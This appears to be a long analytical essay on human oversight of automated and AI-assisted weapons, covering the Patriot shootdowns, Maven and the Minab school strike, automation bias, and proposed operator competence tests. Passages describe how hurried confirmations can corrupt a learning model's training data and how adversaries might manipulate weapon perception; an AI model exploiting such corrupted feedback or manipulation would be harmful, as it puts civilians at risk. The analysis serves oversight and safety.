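*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been a threat. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley calls the automatic mode's rules "brittle" because they could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. The mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, other than by halting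 it.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of the interception. After the war, the Army was confident in the system and reduced the crews' training and average experience, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, and a technical specialist on the later inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

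In the first incident, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any further shot, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. This precaution contributed to the second incident.

1. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. No missile existed.
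2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile and found the F-18.

The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. The crews had trusted the system without question, as their training and their commanders had taught them to do.

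That training consisted largely of what the Army's board called "rote drills". A crew that completed the procedures correctly was considered ready for duty, whether or not it could tell a real missile from a false one. Hawley says this made the crews brittle in the same way as the software. Both worked well in the situations they had been prepared for but could fail in others.

### Why watching is harder than it looks

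Hawley thinks people are badly suited to supervising a machine that is nearly always right, so he does not believe better drills alone would be enough. A general who asked the laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

People supervising an automated weapon cannot stay alert for hours while nothing happens, and each uneventful day gives them another reason to skip a check. They also understand the current situation less well than if they were controlling the weapon themselves, so they notice trouble later and take longer to respond. Over months, they lose the skills they would need to take over. Simulator sessions help with some of these problems, but the extreme situations in which a person most needs to intervene are the hardest to simulate. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice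 fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to the steps leading to a launch, and put incidents like the two shootdowns into training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the system's classification of a track and show them how to look for evidence for or against it. This gives trainees concrete insight into the system, because they learn which evidence could expose an error without needing to know the code.

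Little else had changed when Hawley wrote in 2017. Courses were not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In operational tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same shootdowns as an example of flawed acquisition and software development. The two explanations are compatible, since Hawley also complains that the Pentagon fixes its requirements early and tests with operators too late to change the design. Training cannot add a decision point that the software lacks, although it can teach a crew to doubt a track.

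### How a hurried confirmation becomes training data

A tired Patriot operator could let one bad shot through, but her inattention did not change how the software would classify the next aircraft. When software learns from its users, an operator's inattention can also affect how it classifies later targets.

*On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback* (2020), by Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman, who all worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes the usual arrangement for defence analysts. The model makes a set of predictions about an image, and the analyst checks each one and corrects the mistakes. The model learns from her answers at once and then predicts again. When she goes off duty, it can train further on everything she has labelled. The model may serve one analyst or combine the work of many.

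Their main example is GRAIT, a tool for tracing the outlines of lakes and other regions in satellite and aerial images. It proposes a few points along a shoreline. The analyst drags misplaced points to the right position, then presses a button to finish the round. GRAIT counts every point she did not move as confirmed and trains on it. In tests on four sets of four images, with no earlier training data, it placed 84% of points correctly.

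GRAIT suits an analyst who has time to check each point. But its record is the same whether she examined a point and agreed with it or never looked at it. Suppose GRAIT shows ten points, two of them wrong, and an analyst in a hurry corrects only one. The model then trains on nine right answers and one wrong one. Its original points match her answers nine times out of ten, although only eight were right.

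The false score could make the next round harder. GRAIT estimates how likely its points are to be wrong and sets the number it shows so that about two will be wrong, to avoid overloading the analyst. If it based that estimate on her answers, it would put its error rate at 10% instead of 20% and show her twenty points instead of ten, and four of them would be wrong.

Scattered mistakes may do little harm, since later answers tend to outweigh them. Mistakes of one kind are worse. Imagine a model that marks buildings near barracks as military, and a batch of 100 such buildings of which ten are schools or clinics. An analyst who checks carefully corrects all ten. One who is rushing corrects four and passes six. She has answered correctly for 94 buildings out of 100, which looks respectable, but most of the examples that could have taught the model about schools near barracks now teach it the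 wrong answer. (These numbers are invented.)

*Automating Automaticity* provides some experimental support for the general mechanism. In its laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on people's more automatic choices seemed to become more biased than those trained on deliberate ones. The experiment concerned social prejudice, not target recognition, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a targeting cell.

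Careful analysts can also be overwhelmed. Michael and colleagues describe a lake whose shoreline was in about the same place in three images and had receded in the fourth. GRAIT had overfitted to the old position, got the new one wrong and underestimated its own uncertainty. They imagine it offering ten points, eight of them misplaced, which would take longer to fix than drawing the shoreline by hand. They suggest asking the analyst in each round whether the workload is too little, too much or fine. A designer could also require a click to confirm each point and keep unexamined points out of the training data, but this would slow the analyst down, and the tool is meant to save time.

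### What Maven proposes and what people check

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, because there was far more footage than analysts could watch. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the data company Palantir. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson compares it to Google Earth. Users see a map covered in white dots, each with information such as its coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe.

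US forces used Maven heavily in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

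Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative intelligence databases. An analyst who spots a mistake in a proposed target could therefore be correcting any of three things.

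| What the analyst's correction changes | Who benefits | What is public about Maven in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The planned strike | People at this target | Human commanders decide whether to strike |
| The intelligence record | Everyone who later uses the database | Maven cannot make this change by itself |
| The model's training data | People at similar places later | Published accounts of the system do not settle whether this happens |

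The last row matters for how the analyst understands the system. If her decisions retrain the model, a careless approval could cause errors on other targets. If they do not, she may reject the same kind of mistake every week without knowing why it recurs.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but has said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

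The school stood fewer than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The evidence about the cause of the strike comes mostly from unnamed officials. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that an initial inquiry pointed to the US military and that an intelligence error was probably responsible. Four months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released formal findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays the fullest account, which Bloomberg published in September. In it, officials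 familiar with the inquiry described an outdated record, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

They also said that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site, such as a playground and separate entrances, but that these observations never reached the main database used for targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* likewise describes a missed note identifying the site as a school. If these accounts are right, people had found the error, but their correction was not used in targeting.

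AI's part in the strike is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing its own sources, called the early speculation about AI wrong. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. The inquiry remains unpublished.

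These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People could have left the record out of date, Maven could have turned that record into a recommendation, and a person could have approved the recommendation. The software might have made the mistake harder to catch by presenting an old entry as a current target or by producing more targets than people could examine. A human planner with the same database might also have put the school on the same list. There is not enough public evidence to tell whether the software made a difference. There is also no public evidence that a learned model misread an image of the school, or that hurried confirmations had taught Maven to treat such buildings as military.

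Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened its reviews of planned targets. These changes give analysts something to check a record against, but an error flagged in Maven stays in the database until someone corrects it there.

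On 16 September, witnesses discussed such systems before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission. She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

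Proposals for a minimum decision time address only the second of her three conditions. At Minab, an officer with a whole afternoon but only the outdated record would have had little reason to object. The officer would also have needed to know how old the entry was and whether independent evidence confirmed that the building was military.

### Does a little knowledge of AI make people rely on it more?

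Automation bias makes all of this worse, since a person who tends to accept a machine's output is less likely to look for a second source. Horowitz and Kahn tested whether this tendency depends on what people know about AI. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

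Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they tried to identify ten more aircraft in partly obscured images, with seven or ten seconds to look at each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

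The researchers also built an index of each person's background in AI from a two-question quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. The table shows the predicted chance that someone would change an answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
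| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with some background in AI followed the advice more than people with none, but those with the most background followed it less than those with some. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The advice should have contradicted people in about half of the rounds, so giving way in 25% of all rounds means giving way in roughly half of the disagreements.

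The rise is better supported than the fall. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts. The 16% for the combined index also seems to describe nobody in the sample, because the published coefficients give that figure for an index score of 1 and the highest score anyone reached was 0.86. For a score of 0.86, the coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

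Switching can also correct errors, and the total counts participants who fixed a mistake on good advice together with those who abandoned a right answer on bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn separated the two for people who had done poorly in practice. Among the switches that changed whether their answer was right, about half were improvements at the lowest levels of background, and nearly 70% were at higher levels. So a little knowledge made people readier to follow the AI, but the experiment does not show that it left them worse off than knowing nothing. That danger is more plausible where the advice is usually right, because a person who has learned only that "AI is accurate" will seldom see it give wrong advice.

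A survey can't reproduce the conditions of a command post. Nobody died if a participant chose wrongly, and no participant had sat through an uneventful night before the aircraft appeared. Horowitz and Kahn defend using civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians. Hawley's account gives a reason, which is that drills and a command culture had taught Patriot's junior soldiers to trust the machine. Either could outweigh what a soldier knows about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn themselves recommend studying security personnel and other military tasks.

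The survey also measured general knowledge of AI, whereas the Army's revised Patriot course teaches soldiers how one particular system goes wrong. A soldier could fail the survey's quiz and still know that radar interference can make Patriot detect a missile that isn't there.

### The case for faster targeting

Defenders of these systems reply that people make the same mistakes without them. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a blog post by dolos (2026), compares Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Serbia in 1999, long before Maven existed. The comparison is fair up to a point, since removing the AI would not have updated the record of the school.

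Speed can also save lives. Hawley, who has criticized Patriot, still wants a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who insisted on approving each shot would be overwhelmed and some missiles would get through. ARI, which wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts that AI can sort through more data than any staff could, speed up commanders' decisions and keep a system working after it loses contact with its controllers.

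The argument is strongest for defence against something already in flight. It is weaker for an attack on a building that has stood in the same place for years, because most of the hurry comes from the attacker's own plan. An attacker may have good reasons to hit many sites on the first day, before the enemy can disperse, but planners can check fixed sites before that day.

The evidence so far does not support the claim that these tools reduce harm to civilians overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the United States introduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, since other features of a campaign can change at the same time. Today's Maven is also a very different system.

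Semafor also notes that automation could be safer on average and still kill more people by increasing the number of strikes. Suppose planners working by hand hit 2,000 targets and get 1% wrong, which makes 20 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets them hit 11,000 targets, the number the Trump administration gave for Iran at one point in the war, they make 55 mistakes. The percentages and the 2,000 are invented. A commander told only that the error rate had fallen would not know whether the total number of mistakes had risen or fallen.

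The most practical reply is that software could do some of the checking. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Because these comparisons would use a source outside the military's records, they could catch an error that every military user had inherited. They would also give analysts more flags to examine. For a site like the school at Minab, a flag would help only if whoever received it could hold the strike and get the record changed. The analysts who had already noticed the playground there apparently did not manage to do that.

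## How much an operator must understand: the rules and the arguments

If the officials' accounts of Minab are right, the analysts who noticed the playground knew more about the site than the person who approved the strike. Laws and policies on autonomous weapons describe in some detail who is responsible for such a decision, but they are vaguer about what that person must understand. Most require "appropriate", "adequate" or "sufficient" understanding and leave the armed forces to decide how much that is.

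### What the official texts require

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have been public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the Pentagon expects of operators.

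The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put similar requirements into law. It finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises the relevant sections. According to BillTrack50 (2026), on 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to begin considering the bill. The committee drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which sets out detailed requirements for operators.

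Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI from November 2024. It applies five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022, one of which concerns understanding.

| Text | What it requires for operators |
|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | Systems that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and have an interface "readily understandable to trained operators" |
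| White House memorandum | Controllable systems, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed" |
| Senate committee's bill, as the Arms Control Association summarises it | Adequate monitoring data, human supervision, and a way to intervene or stop the system |
| Kelly's bill | Enough information about "status and decision logic" for operators to "understand, oversee, and exercise functional control" |
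| JSP 936 | Systems and outputs "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" |

These phrases set very different standards. An operator can have plenty of monitoring data, such as a drone's position, battery level and camera feed, without knowing that it is about to fly through a window. Similarly, a system would meet the memorandum's definition of controllability if the operator could see a bad result and respond, even if she had no idea how her response would affect a learning agent. The memorandum also calls for systems to be steerable, which means that someone can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, but it does not specify whether that someone is the operator, the developer or a commander.

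Kelly's bill comes closest to giving operators a right to know a system's reasons, because it mentions "decision logic". But its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", so the developer of a neural network could argue that a readable account of the network's logic is not practicable. The bill would also have operators take regular proficiency tests in identifying targets and judging threats by hand. These would be a useful check on whether an operator could do the job without the machine, but they would not show whether she could tell when the machine was going wrong.

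The bill on which the committee based most of its text has more useful wording, requiring operators to "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors" (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). Operators cannot detect unintended behaviour without some idea of what the system normally does, so this wording implies a standard that a force could test.

The Pentagon's directive relies more on training and care. It requires training that covers a system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate these weapons must also act with appropriate care and within the law of war. The British ministry accepts more openly that some machine learning systems are hard to explain fully, and says that the understanding a person needs depends on their role. This may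 include knowing where a system should not be used and how it can fail.

International law may eventually be more specific. On 21 November 2026, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to work on new rules for autonomous weapons over the next two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasises the lack of a firm commitment. For now, states must rely on older law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. That duty applies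 whether a person or a machine proposed the target, but it does not settle how well the attacker must understand the machine.

### The demand for reasons

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Article 36, a British group, has long argued that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force. Users can hardly have that control if they don't know what will trigger an attack.

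The best argument for requiring operators to know a system's reasons is that it can perform well in tests while relying on a bad rule. Suppose a system labels vehicles as military or civilian and is right 98% of the time in tests, partly by checking whether a vehicle stands on bare earth, because most of the military vehicles in its training pictures did. An operator who knows only the 98% figure will trust the system in a farming village, where tractors also stand on bare earth. An operator who knows about the rule will distrust it there, because she can foresee that it may label tractors as military. Past results couldn't warn her of this failure if it had never happened before.

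Reasons also matter afterwards, when investigators can ask a soldier why he fired and compare his answer with what he could have known. If a machine proposed the target and nobody can explain why, the person who approved it can say only that the system is usually right, and the investigators may never learn whether the machine's next proposal has the same fault.

True reasons are hard to get, because saliency maps and language models can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. A strict requirement for reasons would therefore either rule out most neural networks or encourage suppliers to attach a persuasive explanation to each one.

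The Red Cross's wording may be less strict than it sounds, because it concerns a weapon's effects. A user might satisfy it by explaining what will set the weapon off, what it will hit and how long it will search, without describing the network inside. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as an explanation. Few current learning agents qualify if an explanation must cover how the machine reaches its decisions. If the circumstances and results of its actions are enough, the Red Cross's position is close to that of people who think operators need only a working grasp.

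### A working grasp of behaviour and limits

A dog handler knows how her dog behaves when it finds something, which substances it has learned to detect, and how its work deteriorates when it is hot or tired. She uses this to decide when to send the dog in and when to ignore it. She cannot say how its brain distinguishes explosives from soap, and knowing more about its neurons would not help her at a checkpoint.

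On this view, an operator of a learning agent needs the same kind of knowledge. The experiments with explanations give this view some support. In the strategy game that Anderson and colleagues tested, the people who could best describe the agent's reasoning did not reliably predict its next move. If an operator needs to predict the agent's actions to intervene in time, she should spend her training hours watching it act in varied conditions instead of studying how it works.

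A learning agent's mistakes are harder to anticipate than a dog's. People have worked with dogs for thousands of years and can see when a dog is tired. A neural network can perform perfectly in heavy rain and then fail because someone has painted a door. Its mistakes need not resemble those of a person or an animal, so an operator who relies on her intuition about what is difficult will misjudge where it is likely to fail. She therefore needs to be shown the agent's known failures to understand it well enough to work with it. The revised Patriot course does something like this with radar tracks.

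This also answers part of the argument about reasons. If the developers know that the system relies on bare earth, they can tell the operator in the farming village "do not trust it where civilian vehicles park off the road", so she does not need to discover the problem herself. The warning describes behaviour and limits, although someone had to study the mechanism to write it. The difficulty remains for faults the developers have not found.

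### Testing and limits in place of live insight

The philosopher Nathan Wood is sceptical about how much explanations can do for soldiers. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that explainability is not an issue for the many autonomous weapons that contain no AI, and that simpler AI systems are easy to explain. When a system is opaque, explanations mainly help the people who design and repair it. They matter much less to the people who use it in the field, who need good teamwork between person and machine more. He also warns that an explanation may lead users to think a system is less likely to make mistakes.

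If explanations belong mostly in the workshop, a force needs another source of assurance in the field. It can test a weapon thoroughly before use and then restrict where, when and against what people may use it. For example, a homing torpedo might be limited to attacking large warships, for twenty minutes, in a patch of sea that no civilian ship can enter. The officer who launches it needs to know very little about its software, because there is hardly anything in the water that it could wrongly attack. The Pentagon's directive already uses limits of this kind by requiring a weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.

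This approach leaves the hard questions to testers, who have instruments and weeks to work, rather than to an operator who may have seconds. The operator no longer has to judge the torpedo's choices, but she has to know whether the sea is still empty, because a limit protects people only if someone notices when it no longer holds. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, became dangerous when crews used it among friendly aircraft.

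When an operator's corrections retrain an agent, the tests may no longer apply, because they were done on an earlier version. Wood's division of labour suggests that this operator needs more insight than a colleague who only launches and recalls the same drone. If explanations are for people who design and repair systems, an operator who also trains the agent has taken over part of that work.

### Agents that nobody understands well enough

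Some critics of military AI doubt that testing, training or explanation can ever be enough for certain systems. They can point to a statistical limit on testing. If a system makes no serious mistake in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a serious mistake, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a force that used the system 10,000 times would expect ten serious mistakes, even if the trials had matched wartime conditions exactly.

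They will not be a perfect copy, partly because the enemy will be looking for situations that the testers missed. In a letter, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asks the Pentagon how it will prevent adversaries from manipulating its weapons to cause friendly fire or kill civilians. An operator can learn to recognise smoke or snow as unfamiliar to the network, but an enemy could change a scene in a way that affects the network and looks ordinary to her. If the agent keeps learning during operations, or works among many other learning agents, she may be supervising a combination that nobody has tested.

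This argument is hard to answer for an armed agent searching a town for targets. A good operator could help only with mistakes she recognised, and the worst ones might look normal. The argument is much weaker when the possible harm is small. An unarmed drone that misjudges a doorway may be lost or give the squad a false picture of a room, and a commander can plan for both.

Refusing to use a system also has drawbacks. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said in January that moving too slowly is riskier than the effects of "imperfect alignment". Hegseth may be right about some systems, particularly those that defend ships and bases against missiles. But developers spend months or years building an agent, while testing what an operator understands about it takes days or weeks, so the need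 for speed is a poor reason to skip the test.

### The case for a minimum

An operator cannot fully understand a neural network, since even its developers cannot tell from its weights why it produced a given output. Trying to understand nearly everything about it can make her worse at her job. In the Army's convoy experiment, one extra detail made operators complacent again. People who had the complete rules for a game still often misjudged what those rules allowed.

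If she has no insight, she can only guess at corrections. If she says "wrong" and the drone repeats the mistake, she cannot tell whether to repeat the word, say it sooner or stop saying it. She might still improve the drone by luck. Engineers might also keep only her helpful feedback, as the airport researchers tried to do. But then the engineers decide what the drone learns, so they need the insight instead.

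The useful amount of understanding therefore lies between everything and nothing. It may differ from job to job, and some agents may not allow an operator to reach it. A unit would have to set a minimum for each role, version of an agent and kind of place. If well-trained operators still cannot reach the minimum, the unit should give the agent an easier job or not use it. Some systems are beyond adequate understanding, as the critics argue, but the unit would identify them by testing.

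Testing operators can also show how much they need to know an agent's reasons. An explanation should be part of their training if seeing it helps them predict the agent better or correct it more accurately, but not if it only makes them feel better informed.

The three abilities in the provisional definition of minimal workable insight can be used as checks, and two more checks can be added. The naval game showed the need to trace a bad result to its cause, and the Patriot shootdowns showed the need for time.

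1. She can predict what the agent will do in cases she has not seen before.
2. She can recognise conditions that its training did not cover.
3. She can foresee what a correction will change, including in places she was not thinking about. If several agents or decisions contributed to a bad result, she can first pick out the one responsible.
4. She has enough time to act on what she notices.

The fourth check depends on the machine and the mission as much as on the operator, so a commander can sometimes fix a failure without retraining anyone.

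### A pass-or-fail test for a scouting drone

In a hypothetical example, an unarmed drone searches buildings ahead of an infantry squad. At each entrance, its learned policy determines whether it goes in, waits, or looks for another way in. The operator can take over at any time, and her ratings go into later training. The Pentagon's directive does not cover unarmed drones, so a unit would adopt a test like this one only by choice. All the numbers are invented.

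For the first check, she watches 20 recorded approaches that are new to her and predicts what the drone will do next. The drone went in on 11 of them, so answering "it goes in" every time would score 11 without any understanding. The unit therefore sets the pass mark at 16, which a person with a 55% chance of being right on each recording would reach only about 2% of the time.

For the second, she watches ten clips. Five show something that was not in the drone's training, such as smoke or a lobby lined with mirrors. She has to flag at least four of these. She can raise no more than one false alarm, because an operator who distrusts everything will stop the drone at every door.

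For the third, she rates one entry as too fast. Engineers use the rating to update a copy of the policy, then run the old and new versions through ten fresh scenes. The two behave differently in four. She has to predict which scenes will change and get at least eight of the ten right, including at least three of the four changes. Answering "no change" for every scene would get six right.

The fourth can be calculated. The drone first shows its chosen entrance on her screen when it is 25 metres away. At 5 metres per second, it arrives five seconds later. The radio link and braking take one second, which leaves her four seconds to react. In drills where she also has to answer the squad's radio, she must react within those four seconds in at least nine out of ten attempts.

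| Check | Pass mark | Her result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict unseen cases | 16 of 20 | 17 | Pass |
| Spot unfamiliar conditions | 4 of 5, with at most 1 false alarm | 4, with 1 false alarm | Pass |
| Foresee a correction's effect | 8 of 10, with 3 of the 4 changes | 7, with 2 of the changes | Fail |
| Act in time | Within 4 seconds in 9 of 10 drills | 3.2 seconds or less in 9 of 10 | Pass |

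She fails the test because she expected the drone to slow down at doorways but missed that it would also slow down in open courtyards, where an enemy could easily shoot it down. As with the cyber defence system's reliability score, an average would hide this weakness.

The unit can use the result to decide what to do next. She can supervise the drone with its learning switched off, because her takeovers would then affect only the flight in progress. A qualified trainer can review her ratings before they go into the next update. Meanwhile, she can practise by comparing old and new versions in scenes that nobody has corrected, then retake the third check with different scenes.

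A change in tactics can also affect whether the operator passes the test. If the commander wants the drone to fly at 8 metres per second, it will arrive after about 3.1 seconds, and the operator will have only 2.1 seconds to react. She would then fail the fourth check, although her understanding had not changed. The commander could keep the lower speed near buildings or make the drone show its intended entrance sooner.

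### How a minimum could go wrong

Any test can become a formality, as the Patriot crews' drills did. A unit short of drone operators would have an incentive to reuse the same 20 recordings until everyone passed. The Pentagon's record with its existing guidelines on responsible AI is not encouraging. NPR reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects in a review published in October. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after it entered service. The Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February. But the guidelines are a memo and do not bind anyone as a formal instruction would, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not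 show that binding requirements would also fail.

Fresh recordings and outside examiners would make the test harder to fake. Under Kelly's bill, the Pentagon's director of operational testing would certify certain autonomous weapons and publish standards for them, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. The committee's version also gives that office a central role in testing. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Without enough staff, the office would probably end up only checking forms.

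Retraining the agent is a more basic threat, because a passed test is weak evidence about an agent that has since changed. Kelly's bill would require new tests after any significant software update, and continuous retraining of personnel as systems change. It does not define "significant", which is a problem with learning agents because the length of a feedback session can be a poor guide to how many decisions it alters. The White House memorandum would stop companies from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That is a useful protection, but an official could approve an update without the drone's operator ever hearing about it.

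After each update, operators could be tested only on scenes where the agent's behavior had changed, instead of repeating the whole test. Engineers could find these scenes by running the old and new versions through 5,000 recorded ones. If the two versions disagreed in 2% of them, that would give 100 examples, and an operator could be tested on 20 of those in less than an hour. This would focus her attention on the changes, which people in Solomon and colleagues' experiment often missed. The method cannot work for an agent that updates itself every few minutes in the field. Such an agent would have to save what it learned and apply it during a pause, as Yurkovich and colleagues proposed for the Marines' robot.

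Rare failures are the hardest problem. A score of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%, and 20 recordings are unlikely to include a situation that occurs once in 1,000 flights. More recordings would narrow that range but do little to capture such rare situations. Reports from other units would help more. The committee's bill and Kelly's bill would both create a central record of failures and near misses, so a near miss at one base could be used as a test question at all the others. Kelly's bill would include cases in which a system selected a wrong target but nobody fired, and would let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal.

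Some failures will still be new to everyone. In those cases, the operator's understanding matters less than how much harm the agent can do before someone stops it, and limiting how the agent is used protects better than raising the pass mark for operators. A unit might reasonably accept a score from the operator of an unarmed drone that it would reject from the operator of an armed one.

Two other proposals apply after an operator has qualified. The first is a minimum decision window, which would prevent anyone from approving a target until a set time had passed. At ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. A force with only seven qualified people would have to spread the work over three days or cut the list. The window therefore limits how many targets a force can approve with the staff it has, which may be the proposal's main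 benefit.

A window makes no sense against a ballistic missile that will land in four minutes. The commander has to deliberate earlier, when deciding whether and where to switch on the automatic mode. Even for a fixed building, extra time does not correct an outdated record.

The second proposal, active cross-checking, is meant to make the time useful. The analyst records her own judgement of what the building is before she sees the machine's recommendation. She then has to name a source that the machine did not use, with its date. A search might have turned up the website of the school at Minab, for example. Cross-checking takes longer than pressing "approve", and it works only if the sources really are separate.

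Supervisors could test whether analysts are really checking by planting known errors in the queue. Airport security similarly inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. If an analyst catches 19 of 20 planted errors in the first hour of a shift and 11 in the eighth, her commander has good evidence that the shift is too long. In a targeting system, though, a planted error is a false target, so the software must prevent anyone from sending one to a weapon.
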